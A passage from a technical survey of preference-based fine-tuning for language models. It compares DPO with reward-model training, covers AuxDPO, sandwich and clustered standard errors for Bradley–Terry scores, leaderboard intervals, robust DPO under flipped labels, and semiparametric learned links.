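The difference also affects how much data each route needs. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses, in which only $k$ of $d$ features of the first token affect the reward. With $n$ comparisons, a reward model fitted to be sparse can achieve a squared error in its score gaps of order $k\log d/n$. DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$, because averaging over possible second tokens makes its target depend on all the features. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, these errors are roughly $69/n$ and $1{,}000/n$, ignoring constants. The result depends on a special construction and on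 an estimator that exploits sparsity, but reward models also outperformed DPO's implicit scores when data were scarce in experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 real comparisons.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) find a similar gap in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, holding the data, loss and underlying language model fixed. They compare scores from an added output layer with scores from the model's own log-probabilities, as in DPO. The log-probability scores often generalise worse, particularly when the test responses use different tokens from the training responses. So even a policy large enough to express the right reward may not learn it from the available comparisons.

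### Whether equivalence depends on the reference policy

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the routes can part for another reason, the quality of the reference policy. For a pair in which people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, the best KL-penalised policy satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

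If the reference policy favours $y_2$ strongly enough, the right-hand side is negative, and even the best policy gives $y_2$ the higher probability. The paper's main theorem is that DPO and two-stage training have the same objective if and only if this does not happen for any pair in the data.

The theorem fails for ordinary preference data. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer $y_1$, so the reward gap is 0.85, and let $\beta$ be 0.1 and the reference log-odds be −10. Two-stage training with exact rewards gives log-odds of $-10+8.5=-1.5$. In DPO, the implicit score gap $u$ is 0.1 times the change in log-odds. The expected DPO loss, $-0.7\log\sigma(u)-0.3\log\sigma(-u)$, is lowest at $u=0.85$, which also gives log-odds of −1.5. Both methods therefore reach the same policy, although the pair violates the theorem's condition.

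The proof mistakenly counts only the records in which $y_1$ won. If those were the only records, raising the log-odds would always lower DPO's loss, whether or not the pair met the condition. This is the familiar problem of unanimous votes, which also makes a separately trained reward model diverge. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the algebra behind DPO holds whichever response the best policy favours.

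Their measurements are more useful than the theorem. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference policy and $\beta=0.1$, the best policy would still favour the rejected response in 45.5% of pairs. The reference log-odds had a standard deviation of about 47, but the rewards shifted them by only 0.2 on average. That shift implies an average reward gap of 0.02, which corresponds to a 50.5% choice probability under Bradley–Terry. The rewards were therefore probably not on the log-odds scale, but even a gap of 1 would shift the log-odds by only 10. Favouring the rejected response may be harmless in many of these pairs, because a long response usually has a far lower total probability than a short one, however good it is.

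A poor reference policy can still do real harm. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on rejected responses from 20% of the data, then ran DPO on the rest. The resulting model had a length-adjusted win rate of 17.2% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers against a baseline's. Their method, which adds a margin to the DPO loss, reached 27.6%. This is a good reason to doubt the penalty for moving away from a bad reference policy, but two-stage training uses the same penalty.

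### AuxDPO and its null-space constraint

Gopalan and colleagues propose a method called AuxDPO to remove the dependence on counts without training a separate reward model. It starts from the observation that a limited policy cannot respond to every difference between rewards. When $\beta$ is large, the policy stays close to its starting parameters $\theta_0$, and two-stage training with an exact reward moves them by approximately

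$$\theta-\theta_0 \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\,F^{-1}\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y).$$

The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how quickly the policy changes as its parameters move. (If $F$ has no inverse, a pseudo-inverse takes its place.) The reward enters only through the sum. We can therefore add any quantity $\delta(y)$ to the reward without changing the resulting policy, as long as

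$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\delta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y)=0.$$

The $\delta$ that satisfy this equation form its null space. AuxDPO adds an auxiliary variable $\delta(y)$ to DPO's implicit score for each response, and trains $\theta$ and $\delta$ together while constraining $\delta$ to this null space. The auxiliary variables absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot use. After training, the developer discards them and keeps the policy.

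For D, E and F, the gradients of the log-probabilities at $\theta=0$ are 1, −1 and 0. The constraint therefore requires $\delta_D=\delta_E$ and leaves $\delta_F$ free. The true rewards split accordingly:

$$(1,\,2,\,0) = (-0.5,\,0.5,\,0) + (1.5,\,1.5,\,0).$$

The first part is a reward that the policy can express, with $\beta\theta=-0.5$, and the second satisfies the constraint. Together they fit all three choice probabilities exactly, so the comparison counts don't change the answer as long as the comparisons connect the responses. In the simulations, AuxDPO reached $\theta=-0.50$ both with equal counts and with ten times as many D–F comparisons, which gives an expected reward of 1.20.

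The true optimum for $\beta=1$ is about −1.00, with an expected reward of 1.42. AuxDPO falls short of this because it relies on an approximation for large $\beta$, where the policy barely moves. It moves the policy in the right direction here, but it matches two-stage training only when the penalty is strong.

The constraint is also harder to apply to a language model. In the theory, possible responses far outnumber parameters, which leaves a large null space. A training set has far fewer responses than an 8-billion-parameter model has parameters, so the responses' gradients will usually be linearly independent. Only $\delta=0$ would then satisfy the constraint exactly over the dataset, and AuxDPO would reduce to DPO. The large-model version instead penalises violations within each batch and includes a term that keeps $\delta$ away from zero. Its auxiliary variables probably lie outside the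 null space on which their justification depends. This version also reserved about three times as much GPU memory as DPO on most of the processors.

The method nevertheless did well in tests. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B either on UltraFeedback, which contains general instructions, or on pairs of right and wrong answers from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions with ten options each, with a fifth of the questions held out for testing. They then measured the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro. DPOP is a variant of DPO that also rewards a high probability for the chosen response.

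| Training data | Before training | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 32.6% | 39.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.4% | 46.6% | 47.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |

Training on UltraFeedback with DPO lowered the model's accuracy in five of the ten subjects reported, including history and law, while AuxDPO raised it in all ten. In other experiments, AuxDPO's advantage was especially clear when only a small part of the network could be trained, which fits the idea that it helps policies that are limited in what they can learn. AuxDPO is meant to imitate the policy that two-stage training produces, but the experiments did not include two-stage training, so they cannot show whether it gets close.

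The MMLU-Pro results provide even less evidence about misspecified human choice. UltraFeedback's ratings come from a language model, and MMLU-Pro's pairs come from an answer key. Exam accuracy measures whether the model picks the correct option, so it would not show whether a policy misjudges which of two acceptable answers people prefer.

The theory also doesn't suggest that AuxDPO would help with that problem. Each auxiliary variable belongs to a single response, so adding it to the implicit score still gives one score per response. For A, B and C with equal counts, the combined scores converge to those of an unrestricted reward model. With the one-parameter policy and $\beta=1$, AuxDPO ends at $\theta=-0.15$, slightly further in the wrong direction than DPO, and still makes B more likely than A.

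## Stating uncertainty that stays valid under misspecification

The limits worked out so far are what a loss approaches with unlimited votes. A developer with 10,000 votes has only an estimate of that limit and needs to know how far off the estimate might be. Statistical software usually reports a standard error whose formula assumes that the choice model is right. The sandwich variance drops this assumption and measures how far the estimate is likely to be from the pseudo-true parameter, which may itself be far from what the developer wants to know.

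### Deriving the sandwich variance

At the fitted parameters $\hat\theta$, the average gradient of the loss is zero. If $\hat\theta$ is close to the pseudo-true parameter $\theta^*$, a first-order expansion of that condition gives

$$0 = \frac1n\sum_i \nabla\ell(z_i;\hat\theta) \approx \frac1n\sum_i \nabla\ell(z_i;\theta^*) + H\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*), \qquad H = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla^2\ell(z;\theta^*)\big].$$

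The matrix $H$ is the curvature of the expected loss. Solving for the error gives

$$\sqrt n\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*) \approx -H^{-1}\,\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_i \nabla\ell(z_i;\theta^*).$$

The gradients on the right have mean zero, because $\theta^*$ minimises the expected loss. If the records are independent, the central limit theorem makes their scaled sum approximately normal, with variance $G = \mathbb{E}[\nabla\ell\,\nabla\ell^\top]$. Therefore

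$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac1n\,H^{-1} G\, H^{-1}.$$

The name comes from the formula, which places $G$ between two copies of $H^{-1}$. Noisier gradients increase the variance of the estimate, and stronger curvature reduces it.

When the model is right, $H$ and $G$ are equal. The model's probabilities $p_\theta(z)$ sum to one for every $\theta$, so differentiating the sum twice must give zero. This yields

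$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla^2\log p_\theta\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log p_\theta\,\nabla\log p_\theta^\top\big] = 0,$$

which is $H=G$ once we write the loss as $-\log p_\theta$. But the expectations here are under $p_\theta$ itself, so the argument works only if the model generated the data. In that case the sandwich reduces to $H^{-1}/n$, the usual variance.

### Both matrices for the Bradley–Terry loss

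For a comparison of responses $i$ and $j$, let $x$ be the vector with 1 for $i$, −1 for $j$ and 0 elsewhere. Let $y$ be 1 if $i$ wins and 0 if it loses, and let $q$ be the fitted probability that it wins. The gradient is $(q-y)\,x$, so

$$H = \mathbb{E}\big[q(1-q)\,xx^\top\big], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}\big[(y-q)^2\,xx^\top\big].$$

Averaging the same expressions over the records estimates both matrices. In *Linear Model and Extensions*, Ding (2024) derives this version for logistic regression in general, so it also covers a reward model that is linear in its features, with $x$ as the feature difference.

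If the true probability is $p$, the average of $(y-q)^2$ for a pair is $p(1-p)+(p-q)^2$. This differs from $q(1-q)$ by

$$(p-q)(1-2q).$$

The difference is zero when the model fits the pair perfectly. It is also zero when $q$ is one half, however bad the fit. If the model understates a favourite's chances, the difference is negative and the usual formula overstates the noise. The formula understates the noise when the model exaggerates the favourite's chances.

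For the running example with equal counts and C's score fixed at 0, the matrices for the scores of A and B are

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0.148 & -0.082\\ -0.082 & 0.139\end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} 0.173 & -0.088\\ -0.088 & 0.123\end{pmatrix}.$$

The table shows the variances they imply for each score difference, multiplied by the number of votes $n$.

| Difference | Pseudo-true value | Usual variance × $n$ | Sandwich variance × $n$ |
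|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | −0.29 | 8.89 | 9.15 |
| A minus C | 0.96 | 9.94 | 11.07 |
| B minus C | 1.25 | 10.59 | 8.80 |

The sandwich variance is larger in two rows and smaller in the third, so robust standard errors are not always larger. Buja and colleagues note in *Models as Approximations* that, in theory, the two kinds of standard error can differ by any amount in either direction.

With 10,000 votes, the sandwich standard error for A minus B is 0.030, and a typical 95% interval runs from −0.35 to −0.23. The usual formula gives the same interval to two decimal places.

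### Freedman's objection

That interval puts B above A with great confidence, although 55% of annotators prefer A. More votes would only narrow the interval. The sandwich estimator corrects the estimated spread but doesn't move the centre.

David Freedman made this objection in *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"* (2006). He argued that the sandwich estimator adds little when the model is nearly right, because the usual standard errors are then nearly right too. If the model is badly wrong, the sandwich may correct the variance estimate, but the parameters are probably meaningless, except perhaps as descriptive statistics.

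Ding reproduces an example of Freedman's in which the log-odds of an outcome are $0.5x^2-3x$, which fall until $x$ reaches 3 and then rise. A logistic regression that assumes the log-odds are linear in $x$, fitted to 100 points with $x$ between 0 and 10, gives a slope of 1.11. The usual standard error is 0.22 and the sandwich standard error is 0.40. The sandwich figure better reflects the slope's sampling uncertainty, but the fitted line still rises for $x$ below 3, where the true log-odds fall.

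The objection is especially strong for votes. In a model of counts, the average can be right while the spread around it is wrong, and the sandwich estimator corrects for the wrong spread. A vote has only two outcomes, so its probability determines its whole distribution. If votes are independent and the sandwich is needed, some of the fitted probabilities must be wrong.

King and Roberts (2015), in *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix*, suggest that the sandwich standard error is better used to detect misspecification. When it diverges from the model-based standard error, they argue, it is very optimistic to assume that the misspecification has biased nothing else. But the two can be close even when the model is wrong. In the running example, they differ by 1.5% for A minus B, and the largest gap in the table, for B minus C, is 9%.

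Harmon and Hoff give the usual reply to Freedman, that a pseudo-true value can be worth estimating in its own right. Buja and colleagues likewise treat regression slopes as summaries of the data's distribution, which exist whether or not the model is true. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) takes this view of scores fitted to a judge's comparisons, and interprets its intervals as intervals for the scores that best summarise those comparisons within the model class.

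The strength of this reply depends on whether the summary is meaningful outside the model. With equal comparison counts, the sign of A minus B is meaningful because the fitted scores have the same order as the average win rates. The interval is then sound evidence that B has the higher average win rate. With ten times as many A–B comparisons, the sign has no such simple interpretation, and an interval published without the comparison counts is hard to interpret.

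A developer can also report intervals for win rates instead of scores. If the 10,000 votes are split equally among the three pairs, they show that 53% to 57% of annotators prefer A to B, and that B's average win rate is 8 to 12 percentage points higher than A's. Both statements are true, and readers can decide which matters to them.

### Votes that are not independent

So far every vote has counted as an independent piece of evidence. In practice, an annotator who likes long answers will push many votes the same way, and an ambiguous prompt will affect everyone who sees it. Clustered standard errors allow for this by adding up the gradients within each cluster, such as all the votes of one annotator, before squaring them:

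$$\hat G = \frac1n\sum_g u_g u_g^\top, \qquad u_g = \sum_{i\in g}\nabla\ell(z_i;\hat\theta).$$

The votes within a cluster can depend on each other in any way, as long as different clusters are independent. The rest of the formula stays the same.

If each annotator casts $m$ votes and the contributions of any two votes from the same annotator have correlation $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. With 20 votes each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the standard error is 1.7 times as large. The interval for A minus B widens to between −0.39 and −0.19, and the 10,000 votes give about the same precision as 3,450 independent ones.

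Collecting more votes from the same people soon stops helping. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists 338,704 conversations from 143 users in Anthropic's preference data and 243,329 from 90,051 users in its own. If votes from the same person had a correlation of 0.1 in both datasets and everyone contributed equally, Anthropic's data would be equivalent to about 1,400 independent votes and the Arena's to about 208,000.

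The figure of 0.1 is an assumption, but a plausible one. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) ranks language models by their research proposals, with six comparisons for each of 200 sets of background literature. Resampling whole sets instead of single comparisons made the intervals 11% to 27% wider, which corresponds to a within-set correlation of roughly 0.05 to 0.12. The ranking was the same in all 10,000 resamples. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports a correlation of only about 0.022 between outcomes on the same prompt, though it measures refusals of biology questions, not preferences.

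The right cluster depends on what makes the votes dependent. *CoArena* (2026), a leaderboard for computer-using agents, clusters by judge. Each task appears only once, so clustering by task would give the same result as not clustering. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) clusters by conversation pair, because 21 language models judge the same pairs and a mislabelled pair can affect every model's results. If each annotator sees many prompts and each prompt goes to many annotators, a developer can compute $\hat G$ clustered by annotator and again clustered by prompt, add the two, and subtract the version that clusters votes sharing both.

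Clustered standard errors require many clusters. Each cluster contributes only one vector to $\hat G$, so with fewer clusters than parameters, some combinations of scores appear to have no uncertainty. *CoArena* publishes no interval in that case. Imbens and Kolesár recommend routinely applying Bell and McCaffrey's small-sample correction to the degrees of freedom.

Even with independent records, the sandwich can do badly in small samples because its estimate is noisy. *Estimation of Rational Inattention--Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) compared sandwich intervals with the usual ones at 50, 100 and 200 observations, and the usual intervals generally came closer to their nominal coverage. Harmon and Hoff trace part of the problem to evaluating the gradient variance at the estimate. They instead test each candidate value using the gradient variance at that value, and keep the candidates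 that pass. In their simulations, this improved coverage in small samples. The method does no worse than the sandwich in large ones.

### Random and fixed comparison designs

The sandwich variance above assumes that pairs are assigned to annotators at random. With 10,000 comparisons spread at random over three pairs, the count for each pair typically differs from 3,333 by about 47. Because the Bradley–Terry model does not fit these votes, these differences change the fitted scores.

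The term $(p-q)^2$ in $G$ accounts for the variance added by that movement. If the developer fixes the counts in advance, the term drops out, leaving $p(1-p)$, and the variance for A minus B falls from $9.15/n$ to $8.55/n$.

Abadie, Imbens and Zheng (2011) work out the general version in *Robust Inference for Misspecified Models Conditional on Covariates*. They define the target by the covariates in the sample (here, the observed comparison counts) instead of by the population the covariates came from. They find that the variance for this target is generally smaller than the usual robust variance, and they argue that the target is also more interesting in some cases.

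The fixed version suits a leaderboard with a preset schedule of matches. The random version usually suits a reward model trained on a sample of users' prompts, because the developer wants to know what another sample would have given. Estimating the fixed version's smaller variance requires separating $p(1-p)$ from the misfit, which is hard without repeated votes on the same pair, so the ordinary sandwich estimator is the cautious choice when each pair has only one vote.

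### Intervals on leaderboards

Chatbot Arena put the pseudo-true reading into practice. Chiang and colleagues define a model's score as the value that minimises the expected Bradley–Terry loss when every pair of models is equally common. Because the site deliberately shows some pairs more often than others, they weight each vote by the inverse of its pair's sampling probability to keep the target fixed.

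They compared sandwich intervals with a bootstrap, which resamples the votes and refits the scores many times. In a replay of 213,576 votes, the sandwich intervals were more stable but wider in small samples, and narrower in large ones, so they chose the sandwich intervals. Coverage was close to the intended level in simulations, but the simulated votes came from a Bradley–Terry model, so the simulations did not test coverage under misspecification, which sandwich intervals are designed to handle. The formula also treats votes as independent, which is less of a concern with fewer than three votes per user than with thousands.

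A model's rank depends on all the models' scores, so Chiang and colleagues widen the score intervals so that they all hold simultaneously. They then rank each model as one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. With 95% intervals, there is at most a 5% chance that any model ranks worse than it should.

Another proposed score is nonparametric and uses observed log-odds directly. To score a model, it adds up the log-odds along a chain of comparisons from a reference model to that model, then averages the totals over all chains that pass through every model. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, every chain gives the same total. If it does not, the score remains statistically valid, but its ranking of models can depend on the arbitrary choice of reference. For example, A scores 1.40 and B scores 1.20 when C is the reference, but A scores 0 and B scores 0.80 when A is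 the reference.

In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026), the developer chooses the target explicitly. Let $\mu(x)$ be the table of choice probabilities for prompt $x$. The developer picks a function $F$ that turns this table into scores, and the target is the average of $F(\mu(x))$ over prompts. The paper's examples include the average win rate, a Bradley–Terry projection that finds the score differences closest to the log-odds, and a random walk that moves from each model to one that people prefer.

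On the running example, the first two rank B first. Their random walk ranks A first because it spends 40% of its time at A and 36% at B. Makur and Singh's walk, which can also stay in place, ranks B first. A valid interval is available for each of these targets, but no interval shows which target to use.

One can estimate a target by fitting the choice probabilities with any machine-learning model and averaging $F$ over its predictions, but errors in the predictions carry over into the scores, so Frauen and colleagues add a correction based on the human votes. Suppose a language-model judge predicts that a response style wins 80% of the time, while people asked about a random tenth of the prompts choose it 70% of the time. The average of the judge's predictions stays at 80% even with more prompts. Adding the average gap between votes and predictions brings the estimate to 70%, and the spread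 of the corrected values gives the interval.

The resulting estimates are also statistically efficient. The method requires that every pair have some chance of being compared at every prompt, and that this chance depend only on what the developer has recorded.

### Why large networks are harder

The derivation of the sandwich requires conditions that a leaderboard can meet but a neural network usually cannot. The version in lecture notes by Breheny (2025) requires a single best parameter and an invertible curvature matrix. Networks usually meet neither condition, because different weight settings can produce identical scores, and the curvature is zero along the directions that connect them. Developers also often stop training before the average gradient reaches zero, so the first line of the derivation fails. Even if the conditions held, $H$ would be impractical to compute for a model with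 8 billion parameters, because it would have about $6\times10^{19}$ entries.

Flat directions cause problems even in tiny models, because votes never determine the constant common to all Bradley–Terry scores. *CoArena* uses a small penalty to make the curvature invertible, but when five models are compared, the penalty alone would add 200 to the variance of every score, making the intervals thousands of rating points wide. Removing the common shift and reporting only what the votes determine solves this, but no short list of directions to remove is available for a neural network.

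One way around this is to freeze the network and treat its last layer as a logistic regression. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, so each matrix in the sandwich variance has a manageable 17 million or so entries. If the features of two responses differ by $x$ and $V$ is the sandwich variance of the weights, the variance of their score gap is $x^\top V x$. But 143 annotators are far too few clusters for 4,096 weights. An interval based on this variance also ignores uncertainty about the features, and is likely to be too narrow if the features were trained on the same votes.

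A developer with enough computing power can instead resample whole annotators, retrain the reward model on each resample, and see how much its scores vary. This variation includes the effect of early stopping, since every run stops by the same rule. Retraining on the same votes with different random seeds is a poor substitute because it doesn't show how much the scores depend on which votes were collected.

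An interval is often easier to compute for the trained policy's performance than for its parameters. Suppose 200 new annotators each compare five of the trained policy's answers with the reference policy's, and the trained policy wins 60% of the 1,000 votes. If votes from the same annotator have a correlation of 0.1, the 95% interval runs from about 56% to 64%. This calculation doesn't require a curvature estimate or a choice model, but the interval applies only to the policy those annotators judged, on prompts like the ones they saw.

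## Losses that relax or drop the choice model

A sandwich interval does not change the pseudo-true scores. To change them, a developer has to change the loss. Several proposed losses drop part of the Bradley–Terry model, but each keeps some assumptions of its own. The table lists them from the smallest change to the largest. The last column shows which response each loss favours in the running example, with equal comparison counts and a uniform reference policy.

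| What the loss gives up | What it still assumes | What it aims for | First among A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free records | One score per response, a logistic link, the same known error rate for every vote | Scores | B |
| A known link | One score per response, one link for all pairs, a policy class that contains the best policy | Scores up to scale | B |
| Either a correct preference model or a known reference policy | That the other one is correct | Win rate against the reference policy | B |
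| Scores | A network that can express every pair's choice probability | A policy that no other policy beats | A, if the KL penalty is weak |

### Randomly flipped votes

Suppose people choose as the Bradley–Terry model prescribes, but every vote has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of entering the dataset the wrong way round. If the true score gap is $d$, the recorded choice probability is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(d) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-d) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(d).$$

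With a constant flip rate, the choice probability is still an increasing function of the same score gap, so the link is wrong but the scores still exist. The earlier example with 10% random answers is the same model with $\varepsilon = 5\%$, because a random answer is right half the time.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct for the flips in the loss. Let $u$ be the score gap in favour of the recorded winner and $\ell(u) = \log(1+e^{-u})$ the usual loss. Their robust DPO loss is

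$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(u) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-u)}{1-2\varepsilon} = \ell(u) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,u.$$

Averaged over the random flips, the left-hand side equals the usual loss on the true vote, because the terms for the reversed vote cancel. The right-hand side follows from $\ell(-u) = \ell(u) + u$ and shows that the correction adds a constant push towards a wider lead for the winner, which undoes the shrinkage that flips cause.

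Conservative DPO, an earlier heuristic, uses the loss $(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(u) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-u)$, which equals $\ell(u) + \varepsilon u$. It shrinks the learned gap, whereas robust DPO widens it, because its loss has the same effect as randomly flipping the already noisy votes a second time. For a pair with a true gap of 4 and 5% of votes flipped, ordinary DPO converges to a gap of 2.65, robust DPO to 4, and conservative DPO to 2.10. Conservative DPO does keep scores finite when votes are unanimous.

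A developer could also put the recorded probability directly into the likelihood. If the flip rate is right, the true scores minimise this loss. That weakens Chowdhury and colleagues' objection that the loss is biased, meaning that its average differs from the average DPO loss on clean votes.

All of this requires knowing the flip rate $\varepsilon$. In the same example, where the true rate is 5%, assuming 3% gives a gap of 3.22 and assuming 6% gives 4.95. If the developer assumes 7%, the robust DPO loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the gap grows, because more than 93% of the recorded votes agree, which a 7% flip rate could not produce. Chowdhury and colleagues assume a known rate in their theory and choose it by cross-validation in practice. Even with the right rate, robust DPO needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many votes as DPO needs with clean labels, which is 1.2 times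 as many at 5% flips and 25 times at 40%.

In the main experiment on robust DPO, GPT-2 Large learned to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. With 40% of the labels flipped, robust DPO reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. On the flipped labels, DPO reached 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. This test favoured robust DPO because the flips had exactly the form that the method assumes. On Anthropic's human preference data, where the flip rate is unknown, robust DPO with an assumed rate of 10% raised Llama 2 7B's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO.

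Later results are less favorable. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, flipped labels in UltraFeedback, gave each correction the true flip rate, and compared the trained policies with one trained by DPO on clean labels. At 30% flips, robust DPO won 40.0% of these comparisons, DPO 34.5% and conservative DPO 29.9%. Robust DPO therefore made up only about a third of DPO's shortfall from an even 50%. In their simulations with no flips, assuming a positive flip rate raised the relative error in the weights from 0.162 to 0.445.

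In the same simulations with random flips, the correction cut the relative error in the weights from 0.632 to 0.406, but the error in their direction stayed at 0.383. This fits the earlier result that a wrong link mainly affects the scale of the weights when the features have a roughly elliptical distribution.

A constant flip rate is also doubtful, because annotators probably make more mistakes on some kinds of pairs than on others. Luo and colleagues therefore give each vote its own reliability weight. A penalty keeps most weights at 1, so a weight falls only when the fitted model strongly contradicts the vote. Their policies won 53% to 55% of comparisons with clean-label DPO at every flip rate. Finding flipped votes may not explain this, because the method also won 52.8% when they had flipped no votes, and a rival method that spread its corrections almost evenly over flipped and unflipped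 votes did equally well.

No such method can reliably detect every flipped vote. Even if the true score gap $d$ is known and a vote is as likely to be flipped as not, the best guess about whether it was flipped is wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, which is 27% at a gap of 1 and 1.8% at a gap of 4. Even a vote that strongly contradicts the model may express a minority's real preference, and discounting it would reduce the influence of people whom pooled losses already serve badly.

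### Learning the link with the policy

A developer who doubts the logistic link but has no particular replacement in mind can let the data determine it. This is the idea behind Semiparametric Preference Optimization, which Kallus derives from the same algebra as DPO. Let the probability of choosing $y_1$ over $y_0$ be $\Phi(r(y_1)-r(y_0))$, where $\Phi$ is an unknown increasing function. If $\pi^*$ is the policy that earns the most reward within a fixed KL budget, its implicit scores $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ match the reward up to a constant that cancels in comparisons, as in DPO. The choice probability is therefore

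$$\Phi(\beta\, t^*) = \Psi(t^*), \qquad t^* = \log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)} - \log\frac{\pi^*(y_0)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_0)}.$$

Economists call this a single-index model because the prompt and the two responses affect the choice only through one number, the index $t^*$. The unknown curve $\Psi$ combines the link and $\beta$. If the policy class contains $\pi^*$, some policy in it and some increasing curve together reproduce every choice probability. DPO is the special case that fixes the curve in advance.

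If the curve is not fixed in advance, a different policy with a different curve might fit the data equally well. With only two possible responses per prompt, for example, index values of 1 and 8 could fit as well as 1 and 2. A third response removes this ambiguity because the gap between the first and third responses must equal the gap from first to second plus the gap from second to third. Kallus requires that the comparisons combine gaps of nearly every size with small further gaps, and that all three pairs in each such triple could appear in the data. A particular prompt may still appear with only one pair, since the policy shares its parameters across prompts.

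Song, Qu and colleagues, in *Semiparametric Analysis for Paired Comparisons with Covariates*, instead get identification from a continuous variable that shifts the outcome and ranges widely enough to outweigh everything else. The variable must also take moderate values. In their toy example, its absolute value is always between 2 and 5 and it decides every match by itself, so a strength gap of 1 produces the same results as a gap of one half. Preference datasets seldom contain an obvious variable of this kind, so Kallus's condition is easier to use.

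Kallus offers three ways to fit the model. They differ in how they handle the unknown curve.

The profiled version adapts a method that Stephen Cosslett published in 1983. For each candidate policy, it finds the increasing curve that makes the votes most probable, then picks the policy with the highest resulting likelihood. Finding the curve is easy. Suppose five comparisons, sorted by their index, have the outcomes loss, win, loss, win, win. An increasing curve cannot fall from the first win to the loss after it, so the algorithm averages those two outcomes and fits 0, ½, ½, 1, 1. Training the policy is harder because a tiny change in its parameters can reorder the comparisons and change the fitted curve. Kallus proves that this version converges to the right policy but does not give a convergence rate.

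The orthogonalised version follows a 1993 paper by Roger Klein and Richard Spady. It estimates the curve at each comparison by taking a weighted average of the outcomes of other comparisons with a similar index. It is called orthogonalised because errors in the estimated curve affect the policy only at second order, so halving them cuts their effect to about a quarter. The estimated curve does not have to increase with the index, so a policy with every preference reversed fits just as well. After training, the developer has to check that a higher index goes with more wins.

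The ranking version builds on Aaron Han's 1987 work and needs no curve. Let $s_i$ be the index in record $i$, measured in favour of the response that won. If the link treats both responses symmetrically, this version counts how often $s_i + s_j$ is positive over all pairs of records. A pair still counts if the policy wrongly trails by 1 in one record but leads by 3 in the other, but not if it trails by 3 and leads by 1. Large mistakes therefore count for more than small ones, without any assumption about the shape of the link. In practice, Kallus replaces the count with the smooth loss $\log(1+e^{-(s_i+s_j)})$, which reintroduces a logistic function. The theorem about the exact count does not cover this loss.

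Manski's maximum score estimator, from 1975, assumes less than any of these. It allows the noise to differ from pair to pair, as long as the better response always wins more than half the votes. That covers the first explanation of A, B and C, in which some pairs are harder to compare. Like the sign estimator, it chooses the scores that predict the most votes correctly, so it ranks A first. But it uses only the sign of each gap, and Kallus doubts that signs alone can determine the right policy for anything much more flexible than linear scores.

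*Sign-SZPO* (2025) also uses signs, but in general reinforcement learning problems. It uses preferences to estimate only which of two policies has the higher value, then uses that estimate to improve the policy. This requires only that people tend to prefer higher reward.

### Evidence for learned links

Kallus tested the three versions on simulated votes, gradually moving the link away from the logistic curve. The task had ten possible actions, and each run used 1,000 comparisons. At the most extreme setting, an action that scores 1 higher than another wins only 56% of votes, and one that scores 2 higher wins 94%. All methods did well when the link was logistic. As the link moved away from that shape, DPO got steadily worse. The ranking version also got worse, though small departures affected it little. The profiled version hardly changed but was less accurate overall. The orthogonalised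 version did best at every setting.

In a second experiment, Kallus fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on pairs of its own responses to 5,000 UltraFeedback prompts. A separate reward model supplied the true scores, and the votes came from the same family of links. DPO again deteriorated and the alternatives performed better, but their order differed from the first experiment. The profiled and orthogonalised versions were unstable, and the ranking version was the steadiest. Because each setting had only four runs, Kallus recommends reading these results qualitatively.

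Both experiments gave every response a true score, so they cannot show how the methods behave when no scores fit. We can work this out for A, B and C. With equal counts and unrestricted scores, the best fit ranks B first, A second and C third, with a curve that predicts the following probabilities.

| Pair | True probability | Logistic link | Learned link |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
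| B over C | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| A over C | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Learning the link reduces the excess loss from 0.039 to 0.0017 nats, but B still ranks first. No increasing link can fit the majority order A, B, C with an excess loss below 0.042 nats, because it would have to give A at least as high a probability of beating C as B has. A developer who judged by the loss would conclude that the original link was the problem and that learning a new one had solved it.

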